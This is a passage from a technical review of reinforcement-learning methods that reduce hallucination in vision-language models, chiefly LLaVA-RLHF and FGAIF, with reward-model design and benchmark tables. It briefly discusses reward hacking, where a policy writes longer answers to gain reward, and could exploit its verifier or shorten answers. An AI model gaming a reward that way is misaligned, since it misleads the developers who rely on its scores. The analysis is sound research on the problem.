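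The largest gains were on LLaVA-Bench, especially its complex reasoning questions, where the 7B model rose from 95.0 to 109.5 and the 13B model from 93.9 to 110.1. Training gave a small bonus for length on these questions. Jing and Du note that such questions often go beyond the content of the image, so strict agreement with it matters less. Sun and colleagues warn that automated judges may favour wordy answers. They also give a less reassuring example of greater helpfulness. Asked where a photo with a "Welcome to Houston, Texas" sign was taken, LLaVA-SFT+ answers that it is the Houston airport, while LLaVA-RLHF names the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental. Houston has a second large airport, and the reference answer identifies the location only as an airport in Houston.

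### Removing the factual information

Sun and colleagues compared several ways of training the 7B policy:

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench score | POPE F1 | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary RLHF, 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 50.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF, 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 48.9 |
| Factually Augmented RLHF, 13B reward model | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 | 51.4 |

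Without the factual information, a larger reward model raised the LLaVA-Bench result by 5.6 points but did not improve the MMHal-Bench score. Sun and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the policy learned to write longer responses instead of more accurate ones. Adding the factual information raised the MMHal-Bench score by 0.3 and barely changed the LLaVA-Bench result.

The 0.3 effect is small, since seven answers moving from grade 1 to grade 5 would produce it on 96 questions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the captions, because Sun and colleagues introduce the correctness rule as part of the same method and attribute the failure of ordinary RLHF to length. A run with the rules but no captions would have shown how much the captions contribute.

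They also tried using the augmented reward model as a filter. They discarded 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's original data according to its scores and fine-tuned on the rest. The LLaVA-Bench score rose from 81.0 to between 81.2 and 81.8, and scores on the other benchmarks barely changed. They suggest this may be because filtered data never shows the model which of its own statements are wrong, or because the reward model is still not very good.

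### An outside test

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, tested LLaVA-RLHF alongside their own method. On Object HalBench, which asks for detailed descriptions of MSCOCO photographs and checks the objects as CHAIR does, 38.1% of LLaVA-RLHF's responses contained a hallucinated object, compared with 63.0% for the original LLaVA. The improvement was smaller on MMHal-Bench, where people looked for all kinds of hallucination and found at least one in 65.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers, compared with 70.8% of LLaVA's. Yu and colleagues did not test LLaVA-SFT+, so these differences reflect the better supervised data as well as the reinforcement learning. LLaVA-1.5, a later model with improved supervised training, did worse than LLaVA-RLHF on Object HalBench (46.3%) but better on MMHal-Bench (52.1%).

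The human judges also found more hallucinations than GPT-4, which had put the rate for LLaVA-RLHF at 57% for the 13B version, the size Yu and colleagues tested, and 68% for the 7B. Yu and colleagues consider GPT-4 unreliable here because it judges from a list of objects and one reference answer, which leave out much of the image. Sun and colleagues had reported 94% agreement between GPT-4 and people, but they measured it on answers from LLaVA and IDEFICS, which they had not trained with their reinforcement learning method.

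### What one score leaves unsolved

The captions give the reward model better information about the image, but the policy still receives a single score that doesn't show which words were wrong.

Yu and colleagues also see problems with the labels. When two long responses each contain mistakes, annotators often disagree on which is better, and even a clear choice doesn't supply the correct answer. The responses also differ in wording and style, and a reward model may learn to score those differences instead of accuracy. In RLHF-V, annotators therefore rewrote only the hallucinated segments, so the two versions differ only where the errors were. With 1,400 such corrections, the share of responses with a hallucinated object on Object HalBench fell from 50.5% for the base model, Muffin, to 12.2%. This suggests that a small number of precise labels can substantially reduce hallucination, but it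 doesn't isolate the effect of using segment labels instead of whole-response labels, because RLHF-V also used a different training algorithm and additional supervised data.

In a footnote, Sun and colleagues also consider separating the kinds of fault by adding a second reward model for honesty alone, which would take priority over helpfulness, but they leave this for future work. FGAIF goes further by dividing hallucination itself into three types and scoring each segment. Its acknowledgements thank Zhiqing Sun, first author of the LLaVA-RLHF paper, and Yushi Hu, second author of the Fine-Grained RLHF paper, for discussing the initial idea.

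FGAIF does not use the captions. Its verifier, LLaVA-1.5, receives only the image and one atomic fact. If it makes the same mistake about the couch as the policy, it will approve the error, whereas a human-written caption could contradict both models. But five short captions may never mention the remote control, leaving the reward model with only the image, and LLaVA-RLHF needs photographs that people have already described. FGAIF can label responses to any image, but the accuracy of its labels is limited by how well the verifier recognizes what the image shows.

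## FGAIF: labelling segments by hallucination type and training three reward models

FGAIF uses two AI models to mark errors, whereas Fine-Grained RLHF used people. ChatGPT breaks each segment of an image description into atomic facts, and LLaVA 1.5 checks every fact against the image. Each segment then gets three labels, one per type of hallucination, and each type has its own reward model. Jing and Du published the method in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, after a 2024 preprint.

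### From a description to labels

The descriptions come from the model that reinforcement learning will later train, a LLaVA with 7 billion parameters. Jing and Du gave it 3,500 photographs from the MSCOCO training set with the prompt "Describe this image in detail." The labels therefore cover mistakes that this particular model makes. Labelling takes four steps:

1. Jing and Du split the description into sub-sentences, which serve as the segments.
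2. ChatGPT lists the atomic facts in each segment under three headings: object, attribute and relation.
3. LLaVA 1.5 receives the image, one fact and a prompt that asks whether the two are consistent. *RLAIF-V* (2025), which presents a later method that also uses AI feedback, identifies this verifier as the 13-billion-parameter version.
4. A fixed rule combines the verdicts into one label per type.

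The prompt for the second step instructs ChatGPT to pick out the elements of the segment, sort them into the three categories and write a fact for each. ChatGPT also receives the rest of the description so it can replace pronouns with the objects they refer to. In the earlier cat response, for example, "with a remote control in its mouth" makes sense as a separate fact only if "its" is replaced with "the cat's". The prompt also tells ChatGPT to leave out subjective remarks, such as those about atmosphere, and facts that appear only in the surrounding text.

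Five worked examples follow in the prompt. One of them is the segment "The image features a red velvet couch with a cat lying on it." Suppose the couch in the photograph is red but made of leather, and the verifier judges every fact correctly:

| Type | Atomic fact | Verdict | Label for the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is a couch. | consistent | 0 |
| | There is a cat. | consistent | |
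| Attribute | The couch is red. | consistent | 1 |
| | The couch is velvet. | inconsistent | |
| Relation | A cat is lying on a couch. | consistent | 0 |

For each type $k$ (existence, attribute or relation), the rule is

$$f^{k}=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i f^{k}_{a_i}\Big)$$

where $f^{k}_{a_i}$ is 1 if the verifier rejects fact $a_i$ and 0 if it accepts it. The sign function turns any positive sum into 1, so one false attribute gives the same label as two. The label also doesn't record whether "red" or "velvet" was wrong, although the verifier's separate verdicts did.

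A segment with no facts of a given type gets the label 2 for that type. Without this third label, a segment that makes no claim about relations would look the same in the training data as one whose relations are all correct. The whole cat response, for a photograph of a cat on a red couch next to a remote control, would get these labels:

| Segment | Existence | Attribute | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
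| A cat is lying on a blue couch, | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| with a remote control in its mouth, | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| and there is also a television. | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each error here affects only one label, but a single error can affect several. If the photograph of the velvet couch had no cat in it, "There is a cat" and "A cat is lying on a couch" would both fail, so the segment would get a 1 for existence and another for relation. A segment that describes the colour and position of an invented object could get a 1 for all three types. Existence errors may therefore have more weight in training than the existence label alone gives them.

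### The three reward models

Each FGAIF reward model has the architecture of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, as in LLaVA-RLHF, and takes the image, the prompt and the whole response as input. It makes a prediction at the end of every segment, whereas LLaVA-RLHF's reward model outputs one number per response.

They can do this in a single pass because of how the language model works. It computes a vector for each token from the image, the prompt and the text up to that token. The vector at the last token of a segment is thus the first one that can draw on the entire segment. A small neural network, the classifier, takes this vector and predicts the segment's label. For the $j$-th segment, whose last token is at position $ind_j$, the prediction and the training loss are

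$$\hat f^{k}_j=\text{MLP}_k\big(\mathbf F^{k}_{ind_j}\big),\qquad \mathcal L_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}CE\big(f^{k}_j,\hat f^{k}_j\big)$$

Here $\mathbf F^{k}$ holds the vectors from reward model $k$, $n$ is the number of segments, and $CE$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the label in the data. For example, the attribute label for the velvet couch is 1. If the attribute model gives that label a probability of 0.2, the loss for the segment is 1.61. If it gives a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. The loss treats 0, 1 and 2 as unordered categories.

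All three reward models train with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. The addition to each weight matrix is the product of two narrow matrices, $BA$. A 5,120 by 5,120 weight matrix, a typical size in a model this large, has about 26 million entries. With a width of 16, the two narrow matrices together have about 164,000, or 0.6% as many. In principle, the three reward models could share one copy of the fixed weights and differ only in their additions and classifiers.

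Jing and Du trained the reward models for 100 epochs, or passes over the data, with a batch size of 4 and a learning rate of 0.00002. With 3,500 responses, this comes to 87,500 updates. LoRA reduces the number of weights that can change, but with so much repetition of a small dataset, the models may still memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones. The preprint doesn't report accuracy on descriptions outside the training data, which would show whether this happened.

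The practical advantage of training reward models, rather than running the labelling steps during reinforcement learning, is speed. Reinforcement learning used 14,000 images twice each, producing about 28,000 responses. Labelling all of these would take a ChatGPT call for each segment and a LLaVA 1.5 call for each fact. A trained reward model scores all the segments of a response at once.

*On-Policy Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback* (2024) presents RLFH, a method for text-only models in which language models check atomic facts against reference text during reinforcement learning. RLFH traces each verdict back to the tokens that express the claim and assigns rewards to those tokens. This keeps the location information that FGAIF discards when it combines the verdicts. RLFH also produces new judgements as the policy changes, whereas FGAIF's reward models learn only from descriptions that the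 policy generated before training.

### Why three models, and what they miss

As Wu and colleagues had argued for text, separate models give scores that show which kind of error occurred and that developers can weight differently. Each model also covers only one kind of error, so it doesn't have to learn how serious a wrong colour is compared with a false object.

These arguments support separate scores, but one network with three classifiers on a shared backbone could also produce them. Jing and Du compare their design with a single reward model that scores whole responses, which removes both the separation by hallucination type and the segment-level scoring. A comparison with one network that gives three scores per segment would show whether the additional models are worth training.

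Each reward model learns to detect one kind of error and ignore the others. The existence model should not lower its score when a response wrongly describes a couch as blue, because "There is a couch" is still true. The relation model's labels cover only facts about two objects, as the extraction prompt requires. If a response says a man is running when the photograph shows him standing still, the error therefore falls outside the relation category. ChatGPT could list the running as an attribute, but none of the worked examples includes an action by a single object.

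The three reward models miss some faults. None of them penalises a description for leaving out the cat, because an omission produces no atomic fact. A segment such as "creating a cosy atmosphere" should get a label of 2 for every hallucination type, whether or not the room looks cosy. Jing and Du plan to add reward models for soundness and fluency, but neither would measure omissions.

*RLAIF-V* objects that FGAIF deals only with image captioning and with three object-related kinds of hallucination. Every response in FGAIF's training data does answer the same request for a detailed description, so a reward model trained on it gets no examples of a misread street sign in answer to a question, or of a wrong inference from a chart. *RLAIF-V* also criticises FGAIF's reliance on ChatGPT, a proprietary model, and uses only open models in its own method.

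### Can a model that hallucinates check facts?

Jing and Du use LLaVA 1.5 as the verifier even though it also hallucinates. They argue that checking a fact is a different task from describing an image, because the verifier only has to give a short yes-or-no answer and models tend not to hallucinate in such tasks. As evidence, they cite FaithScore and FActScore, a method from Min and colleagues (2023) that checks long texts fact by fact.

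Language priors are a plausible mechanism. Once the model has written "couch" and "remote control", a television becomes a likely next object whether or not the image shows one. The verifier receives "There is a television" without that text, so the earlier words can't bias it towards the same error. This should help most with hallucinations that come from context, and much less when the image is hard to make out, for example when the remote control is small or odd lighting changes the colour of the couch.

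FaithScore provides the most direct evidence because it uses the same kind of verifier on the same kind of facts. When Jing and colleagues compared LLaVA 1.5's verdicts with human annotation, about 85% were correct. They also report that FaithScore correlates highly with human judgements, but this is weaker evidence about FGAIF's labels than the 85% accuracy. A score averaged over many facts can rank responses well even when many of the verdicts are wrong, since mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. A label for one segment often depends on only one or two verdicts. FActScore is less direct evidence because it evaluates text without judging an image.

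An error rate of 15% per fact isn't clearly better than LLaVA 1.5's error rate when it describes images, so it doesn't show that checking is easier than describing. Yu and colleagues found a hallucinated object in 46.3% of LLaVA 1.5's detailed descriptions, but each description contains many chances for error. If each one mentioned ten objects, and every object had the same independent chance of being false, a rate of 6% per object would be enough to produce that result. The two figures come from different data, and FaithScore's facts include attributes and relations, which may be harder than objects.

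Jing and Du's own results include a clear counterexample, the original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, which answered "yes" to 99.2% of the questions on POPE. Half of those questions concern absent objects, so it must have said that at least 98% of the absent objects were present. Yet when the same model wrote captions, only 9.1% of the objects it mentioned were absent. It would have been useless as a verifier, even though its answers were short.

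Training on questions of this kind seems to be what matters. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA's POPE F1 rose from 76.0 to 82.7 with supervised data that included yes/no questions. Jing and Du measured only 66.4 for the original model, so the result also depends on the set-up. LLaVA 1.5 also had better supervised training, and its 85% in the FaithScore comparison shows that it is far from answering "yes" to every question.

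A harder problem is that the verifier has to judge claims that a related model has just made about the same image, so the false ones tend to be plausible. On POPE, the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP answered 88.7% of the questions correctly when the absent objects were chosen at random, but 74.4% when they were objects that usually accompany what is in the picture. The drop for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF was much smaller, from 85.2% to 82.3%, so some models cope well with plausible falsehoods. The verifier, LLaVA 1.5, may be one of them. But it belongs to the same family as the policy and uses the same type of image encoder, CLIP, so both models miss any detail that the encoder loses.

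*RLAIF-V* offers some support for checking claims one at a time. Like FGAIF, its method splits responses into claims and has a model judge each one. It then prefers the response with fewer rejected claims, and people agreed with 96.7% of these preferences. When the researchers ranked responses by the percentage of rejected claims instead, agreement fell to 83.3%, even though the verdicts were of the same kind. The rule for combining verdicts therefore matters, and Jing and Du tried only one. The 96.7% figure doesn't measure how many verdicts were right, because a comparison of two responses can be correct despite several mistakes in each.

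The same paper reports that GPT-4V, a stronger model than LLaVA 1.5, regularly misjudged which objects were in an image and how many there were. For their own benchmark, the researchers therefore had the text-only GPT-4 judge responses using a detailed, human-corrected description of each image. Judging a whole response is harder than checking a single claim such as "There is a cat", but a good verifier for single facts may still fail on counts and on small or ambiguous objects.

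So the argument holds in a weaker form than Jing and Du give it. A model with the right training can check most simple facts correctly, and checking them separately removes one cause of hallucination. Whether it catches enough of the false ones to train a reward model is an empirical question.

### How errors enter the labels

Splitting a response into segments can introduce errors. The preprint doesn't give the splitting rule, but if FGAIF splits at commas, as Fine-Grained RLHF does, "a red, velvet couch" would have "a red" in one segment and "velvet couch" in the next. ChatGPT can use the surrounding text to work out what is red, but it may list the couch's colour under both segments or neither.

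The verifier checks only the statements that ChatGPT extracts, so anything ChatGPT leaves out counts as neither right nor wrong. In one of the worked examples in Jing and Du's prompt, "A horse and several cows feed on hay" yields "There are cows". This drops "several", so the segment would pass whether the picture showed two cows or thirty. Jing and Du place MMHal-Bench's counting questions under attributes when they evaluate the model, but the prompt doesn't show ChatGPT how to turn a count into an attribute. Another example lists "There is a selfie" as an object, which a verifier may find hard to judge because the selfie is the picture itself.

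FGAIF relies on one instruction in the extraction prompt to pick out the descriptive segments. FaithScore does this in a separate step, so its 91% agreement with people on that step doesn't apply to FGAIF. If ChatGPT extracts "the room feels welcoming" as an attribute of the room, the verifier has to judge a matter of taste.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the share of false facts that the verifier catches. Before reinforcement learning, FGAIF's policy had a FaithScore of 89.1%, which means the verifier rejected about 109 of every 1,000 facts. If its accuracy on these facts was 85%, as in the FaithScore comparison, 150 of every 1,000 verdicts were wrong. In the best case, all 109 rejections were correct and all 150 errors were false facts that the verifier accepted. It would then have caught 109 of 259 false facts, or 42%. If some of the rejections were mistaken, the share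 would be lower.

This is only an illustration, since the 85% comes from other responses and the verifier may be more accurate on these. But it shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a verifier catches hallucinations when most facts are true. A verifier can be right 85% of the time and still miss more than half of the hallucinations, and each one it misses becomes a false statement labelled as correct in the reward model's training data.

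The combining rule makes false hallucination labels more common in segments with many facts. An example in the prompt, a man taking a selfie in a jacket and bow tie, yields four object facts. If the verifier wrongly rejected 5% of true facts, independently of one another, it would cause a false existence label in 5% of segments with one object and about 19% of segments with four. Detailed segments would then be labelled as hallucinated more often than plain ones even if they were equally accurate, which could discourage the policy from giving detail.

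The last source of error is the reward model itself. It learns from the labels, and the effect of wrong labels depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Random mistakes largely average out over many examples, and a classifier can end up more accurate than the labels it learned from. But if LLaVA 1.5 regularly accepts mentions of a fork next to a plate of food when there is no fork, the reward model will learn to accept them too, and more labels from the same verifier would reinforce the error.

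Comparing the reward model with its training labels would not reveal such a problem. Suppose there are only two labels, 15% of the training labels are wrong, and the reward model's output differs from 10% of them. If all the differences fall on wrong labels, the model classifies 95% of segments correctly. If they all fall on correct labels, it classifies 75% correctly. Its accuracy should also be compared with that of a model that never reports a hallucination. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's sentence-level FaithScore was 72.8%, meaning that about 73% of its descriptive segments had no detected hallucination of any type. If the training labels are similar, a reward model for one type of hallucination could match at least 73% of the labels for that type without ever reporting one.

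The preprint includes no human check of the labels and no accuracy figure for the reward models. The existence labels would have been the easiest to check, because MSCOCO already has human object labels for the photographs Jing and Du used. Checking attributes and relations would have required new annotation. Wu and colleagues paid $1.65 per question for people to mark errors in text. At that rate, checking 200 descriptions would cost about $330 and having people label all 3,500 would cost about $5,800, although image descriptions may take longer to mark. AI feedback therefore saves a modest sum at this scale, and would save a large one only with far more images than FGAIF used.

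## FGAIF: dense rewards in proximal policy optimisation and what they achieved

FGAIF then uses the three reward models to train the policy. The policy describes a photograph, the reward models score each segment of the description, and PPO updates the policy using these scores.

### The reward formula

Jing and Du give the token at position $t$ the reward

$$r_t=-\sum_{k}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[t=ind_j]\;w_k\,s^k_j$$

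Here $s^k_j$ is the score that the reward model for hallucination type $k$ gives to segment $j$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that type. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at position $ind_j$, the last token of segment $j$, and 0 elsewhere, so tokens that don't end a segment get a reward of zero. A high score means a hallucination, and the minus sign turns it into a penalty. If all the weights are 1 and a segment scores 1 for attributes and 0 for existence and relations, its last token gets a reward of −1.

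The preprint doesn't define the score exactly. The reward models predict the labels 0, 1 and 2, where 1 marks a segment with an error of the relevant type and 2 marks a segment with no facts of that type. Using the label itself as the score would penalise a segment with no facts more than a false one. The phrase "creating a cosy atmosphere", with a 2 for every type, would get −6, while a wrong colour would get −1. The probability of label 1 would make more sense as a score. If the attribute model gave a segment an 80% chance of containing an error, the attribute penalty would be 0.8, and a phrase with no facts would receive almost no penalty.

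The preprint doesn't give the weights either, and it reports no runs with different ones. Fine-Grained RLHF was sensitive to its weights, so FGAIF's results may also depend on this choice.

Because FGAIF uses probabilities as scores, no segment's reward can exceed zero. Fine-Grained RLHF gave +1 for a segment without errors, so a true sentence raised the total. In FGAIF, a true sentence adds nothing and a false one lowers the total, so the policy can also raise its total by saying less. BALTO, a later method, tries to balance penalties and rewards between tokens.

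### Which words the penalty reaches

Suppose the policy describes the cat on the red couch as "There is a cat, lying on a blue couch, next to a remote control." The only error is the colour, in the middle segment. To simplify the arithmetic, this example gives each segment ten tokens and omits the KL penalty and the value function. With $\gamma=1$, a token's advantage is then the sum of all rewards from that token onward, each multiplied by $\lambda^k$, where $k$ is the number of tokens by which the reward follows it.

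A sparse reward puts −1 at the end of the response. A dense reward puts −1 at the end of the couch segment and 0 at the end of the other two. The advantages are:

| Segment | Sparse, λ = 1 | Dense, λ = 1 | Sparse, λ = 0.95 | Dense, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a cat, | −1 | −1 | −0.23 to −0.36 | −0.38 to −0.60 |
| lying on a blue couch, | −1 | −1 | −0.38 to −0.60 | −0.63 to −1 |
| next to a remote control. | −1 | 0 | −0.63 to −1 | 0 |

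With $\lambda=1$, the sparse reward penalises every token equally. Under the dense reward, the statement about the remote control gets no penalty because none comes after it, but the correct statement about the cat still gets the full −1.

Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.95 makes the penalty shrink with distance from where it is applied. This helps under the dense reward, because the cat now gets a smaller penalty than the couch. It hurts under the sparse reward because the penalty is largest at the end of the response, so the correct remark about the remote control is penalised more than the wrong colour.

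Penalising earlier words for a later hallucination can be appropriate, because they sometimes make it more likely. For example, a model that has mentioned a dining table is more likely to hallucinate a fork. If the cat segment has no influence on the couch's colour, however, penalising it for an error in that colour only adds noise. The same penalty would follow any other opening just as often, so it averages out over many responses, but the policy needs more responses to learn from as a result.

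A value function removes much of this noise. Suppose the policy gets the colour wrong half the time, and the value function has learned this. Its estimate stays at −0.5 through the cat segment, drops to −1 as soon as "blue" appears, and returns to 0 after the couch segment. With $\lambda=1$, every token up to and including "blue" has an advantage of −0.5, and every token after it has an advantage of 0. If the policy had written "red" instead, every token up to and including that word would have had an advantage of +0.5. The cat segment therefore gets −0.5 half the time and +0.5 the other half, which averages to zero. Because "red" gets a positive advantage, the correct word can become more probable even though the reward never rises above zero.

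With $\lambda=0$, only "blue" would get the −0.5, while with $\lambda=0.95$, a token ten places earlier would get about −0.3. A low $\lambda$ therefore locates errors precisely, provided the value function is accurate.

The value function is easier to learn under a dense reward than a sparse one, because the penalty arrives a few tokens after the wrong word. Even so, whole-response rewards remained common. *TGDPO* (2025), a paper on token-level rewards in preference training, describes a single reward on the last token as typical and delayed feedback as one of the difficulties this causes.

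Jing and Du don't report their $\lambda$, but they write that their use of PPO follows that of Sun and colleagues, who set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1. If FGAIF kept those values, the penalty for an error didn't affect the advantages of later tokens, but it lowered those of earlier tokens except to the extent that the value function had predicted it.

### The training run

Jing and Du trained the policy on 14,000 MSCOCO photographs, again having it describe each one in detail. Two epochs with a batch size of 256 come to about 109 batches. As with the reward models, they trained only small LoRA additions to the weights. Everything ran on one server with four A100 graphics processors.

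FGAIF used only a small amount of reinforcement learning. LLaVA-RLHF's policy made four passes over 72,000 prompts, so it generated about ten times as many responses as FGAIF's. FGAIF's learning rate for this stage, 0.0000001, was also 200 times lower than the rate for its reward models. The optimiser, Adam, usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one update, so with one update per batch, no trained weight would have moved by much more than 0.00001 in total. PPO implementations often make several updates per batch, which would raise this figure, and small changes in many weights can add up. Even so, this training would probably leave the policy close to where it started.

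### Results

Jing and Du computed CHAIR and FaithScore on 1,000 photographs from the MSCOCO validation set. They also ran POPE, MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench. All the models in this table have 7 billion parameters, and "before RL" is FGAIF's policy before reinforcement learning:

| Measure | Plain LLaVA | Before RL | LLaVA-RLHF | FGAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR$_i$ (lower is better) | 9.1 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
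| CHAIR$_s$ (lower is better) | 22.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| FaithScore | 88.9 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| FaithScore, sentence level | 72.3 | 72.8 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| POPE F1 | 66.4 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 83.4 |
| MMHal-Bench score | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.04 | 3.09 |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 76% | 67% | 68% | 36% |
| LLaVA-Bench | 81.0 | – | 94.1 | 100.1 |
| Average length | 216.0 | – | 58.8 | 60.2 |

FGAIF has the best result in every row that measures quality. It also beats the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF on most measures, including MMHal-Bench, where the larger model hallucinated on 57% of questions.

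Models outside the LLaVA family did better on some tests. The 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP had a CHAIR$_i$ of 2.7, a FaithScore of 94.1 and a POPE F1 of 83.7, all slightly better than FGAIF's. Its answers were shorter, with an average length of 46.3, and it did much worse on MMHal-Bench, with a hallucination rate of 58%.

Jing and Du also print two pairs of captions. For a picture of a seagull, FGAIF's caption is "A seagull stands on a concrete ledge near a lighthouse." The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA's caption puts the bird on a pier, adds a boat that isn't there, and describes the bird as enjoying a beautiful day by the lake. FGAIF's caption is more accurate, but less than half as long. The comparison is with plain LLaVA, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning or earlier training caused the difference.

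### How much came before reinforcement learning

Most of the improvement over plain LLaVA on CHAIR and POPE came before reinforcement learning began. CHAIR$_i$ had already fallen from 9.1 to 4.8, and FGAIF's training lowered it by another 0.9. POPE F1 had already risen by 14.6 points, and FGAIF's training added another 2.4.

The likely reason is the supervised data that Sun and colleagues added to LLaVA. Jing and Du write only that they used the same base model as LLaVA-RLHF. But before reinforcement learning, their model scored 1.76 on MMHal-Bench with a hallucination rate of 67%, identical to the results Sun and colleagues published for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-SFT+. FGAIF therefore probably started from LLaVA-SFT+, which makes that model, rather than plain LLaVA, the right baseline for judging the effect of the dense rewards.

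Length also makes plain LLaVA look worse, because its responses were more than three times as long as FGAIF's. The two sizes of LLaVA-RLHF suggest how much length can matter. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 58.8 in length and had a hallucinated object in 7.0% of its captions, while the 13-billion-parameter version averaged 413.8 and had one in 20.3% of them. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at recognising objects, since it did slightly better on POPE.

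The comparison between FGAIF and the smaller LLaVA-RLHF is fairer because their responses were about equally long. FGAIF hallucinated objects in 6.2% of its captions and LLaVA-RLHF in 7.0%. On 1,000 photographs, this is a difference of eight captions, which chance could easily produce. *FINER* (2026), which presents a newer hallucination benchmark, also describes CHAIR as unstable.

Neither CHAIR nor FaithScore counts omissions, but FGAIF's score on LLaVA-Bench suggests that its descriptions did not lose content. FGAIF scored 93.6 on the benchmark's detailed descriptions, compared with 79.0 for LLaVA-RLHF. However, GPT-4 gave the ratings, and a measure such as AMBER's Cover would have tested for omissions directly.

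### Is FaithScore an independent test?

FaithScore rose by 2.1 points during reinforcement learning, but the metric follows nearly the same steps as FGAIF's labelling and may use the same verifier. Jing and Du don't state which verifier they used to evaluate FGAIF. If it was LLaVA 1.5, a policy that had learned to make errors LLaVA 1.5 fails to detect would get a higher FaithScore without becoming more accurate.

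CHAIR relies on human labels, so it offers a partial check on FaithScore. The share of facts that FaithScore's verifier rejected fell from 10.9% to 8.8%, and the share of hallucinated objects under CHAIR fell from 4.8% to 3.9%, both drops of about 19%. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit the verifier, FaithScore should have improved more than CHAIR. But CHAIR checks only whether objects exist, so it can't confirm the improvement for attributes and relations.

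### POPE: fewer omissions, more false objects

FGAIF's POPE F1 is 1.9 points above LLaVA-RLHF's, which looks like a modest reduction in hallucination. The two error rates, calculated in the same way as for LLaVA-RLHF earlier, give a different picture. The first row uses Sun and colleagues' figures for LLaVA-SFT+, and all rates are averages over the three variants of the test:

| Model (7B) | Absent objects accepted | Present objects missed |
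|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-SFT+ | 14% | 20% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 9% | 25% |
| FGAIF | 15% | 18% |

On these questions, FGAIF hallucinated more often than LLaVA-RLHF. The difference was largest on the adversarial questions, where FGAIF identified about 21% of the absent objects as present, compared with about 13% for LLaVA-RLHF. FGAIF's F1 is higher because it missed fewer of the objects that were present.

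This also explains why FGAIF was less accurate than the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF on adversarial POPE, at 79.6% compared with 80.7%. The result is an exception to Jing and Du's claim that FGAIF surpasses that model on all metrics.

If FGAIF did start from LLaVA-SFT+, reinforcement learning barely improved its POPE score. Jing and Du report an F1 of 81.0 for the starting policy, but Sun and colleagues measured 82.7 for LLaVA-SFT+, which would reduce FGAIF's gain from 2.4 points to 0.7. A small gain would not be surprising, because FGAIF's training rewarded descriptions, where the policy can leave out doubtful objects, while POPE's questions are about specific objects.

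### The large gain on MMHal-Bench

FGAIF's strongest result by far is on MMHal-Bench. Its model hallucinated on about 35 of the 96 questions (36%), compared with about 65 for LLaVA-RLHF. A difference of 30 questions is very unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen.

The much larger gain on MMHal-Bench than on other benchmarks is harder to explain. The policy was trained only to write detailed descriptions, yet the share of its captions with a hallucinated object fell by less than one percentage point. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, which consists of specific questions about images, fell by 31 points. Training may have made the policy more cautious in general, which would help with open questions, but the POPE results show no sign of this.

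The grading may account for some of the difference. LLaVA-RLHF's scores in Jing and Du's table are almost identical to those in Sun and colleagues' paper, and plain LLaVA's are exactly the same, so Jing and Du probably copied the baseline scores. GPT-4 would then have graded the baselines in 2023 and FGAIF's answers later, and a different version of GPT-4 may have given higher scores. This can't explain the difference between FGAIF and the variants Jing and Du trained themselves, assuming they graded all of these with the same version.

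A model can evidently do well on MMHal-Bench and still describe images badly. MiniGPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate on that benchmark, 24%, and a higher score than FGAIF, 3.39 against 3.09. But its FaithScore of 63.9 was the worst in the comparison, and its CHAIR$_i$ was 9.4.

Jing and Du also divide the MMHal-Bench scores by type of hallucination:

| Type | Questions | LLaVA-RLHF 7B | FGAIF |
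|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | about 12 | 1.83 | 3.58 |
| Attribute, including counting | about 24 | 2.42 | 3.21 |
| Relation | about 12 | 2.25 | 3.33 |

FGAIF improved on all three, but the samples are small. Moving three or four relation answers from grade 1 to grade 5 would account for the whole gain on relations. MiniGPT-4 scored 3.67 on relations, so FGAIF leads on every type only among the LLaVA-based models.

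People did not judge any of these answers, which matters because Yu and colleagues' annotators found more hallucinations in LLaVA-RLHF's answers than GPT-4 had.

### What each part contributes

Jing and Du trained four variants of FGAIF. Three each omit one of the three reward models, and the fourth replaces all three with one coarse reward model that scores whole responses. The last row repeats the results without reinforcement learning.

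| Training | CHAIR$_i$ | CHAIR$_s$ | FaithScore | Sentence level | POPE F1 | MMHal score | MMHal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGAIF | 3.9 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 74.7 | 83.4 | 3.09 | 36% |
| No existence reward | 4.7 | 6.8 | 89.9 | 73.1 | 81.5 | 2.31 | 56% |
| No attribute reward | 4.1 | 6.3 | 90.3 | 73.7 | 82.4 | 2.56 | 45% |
| No relation reward | 4.2 | 6.4 | 90.3 | 73.4 | 82.6 | 2.64 | 44% |
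| One coarse reward | 4.7 | 7.0 | 89.5 | 72.1 | 81.4 | 2.41 | 60% |
| No reinforcement learning | 4.8 | 7.0 | 89.1 | 72.8 | 81.0 | 1.76 | 67% |

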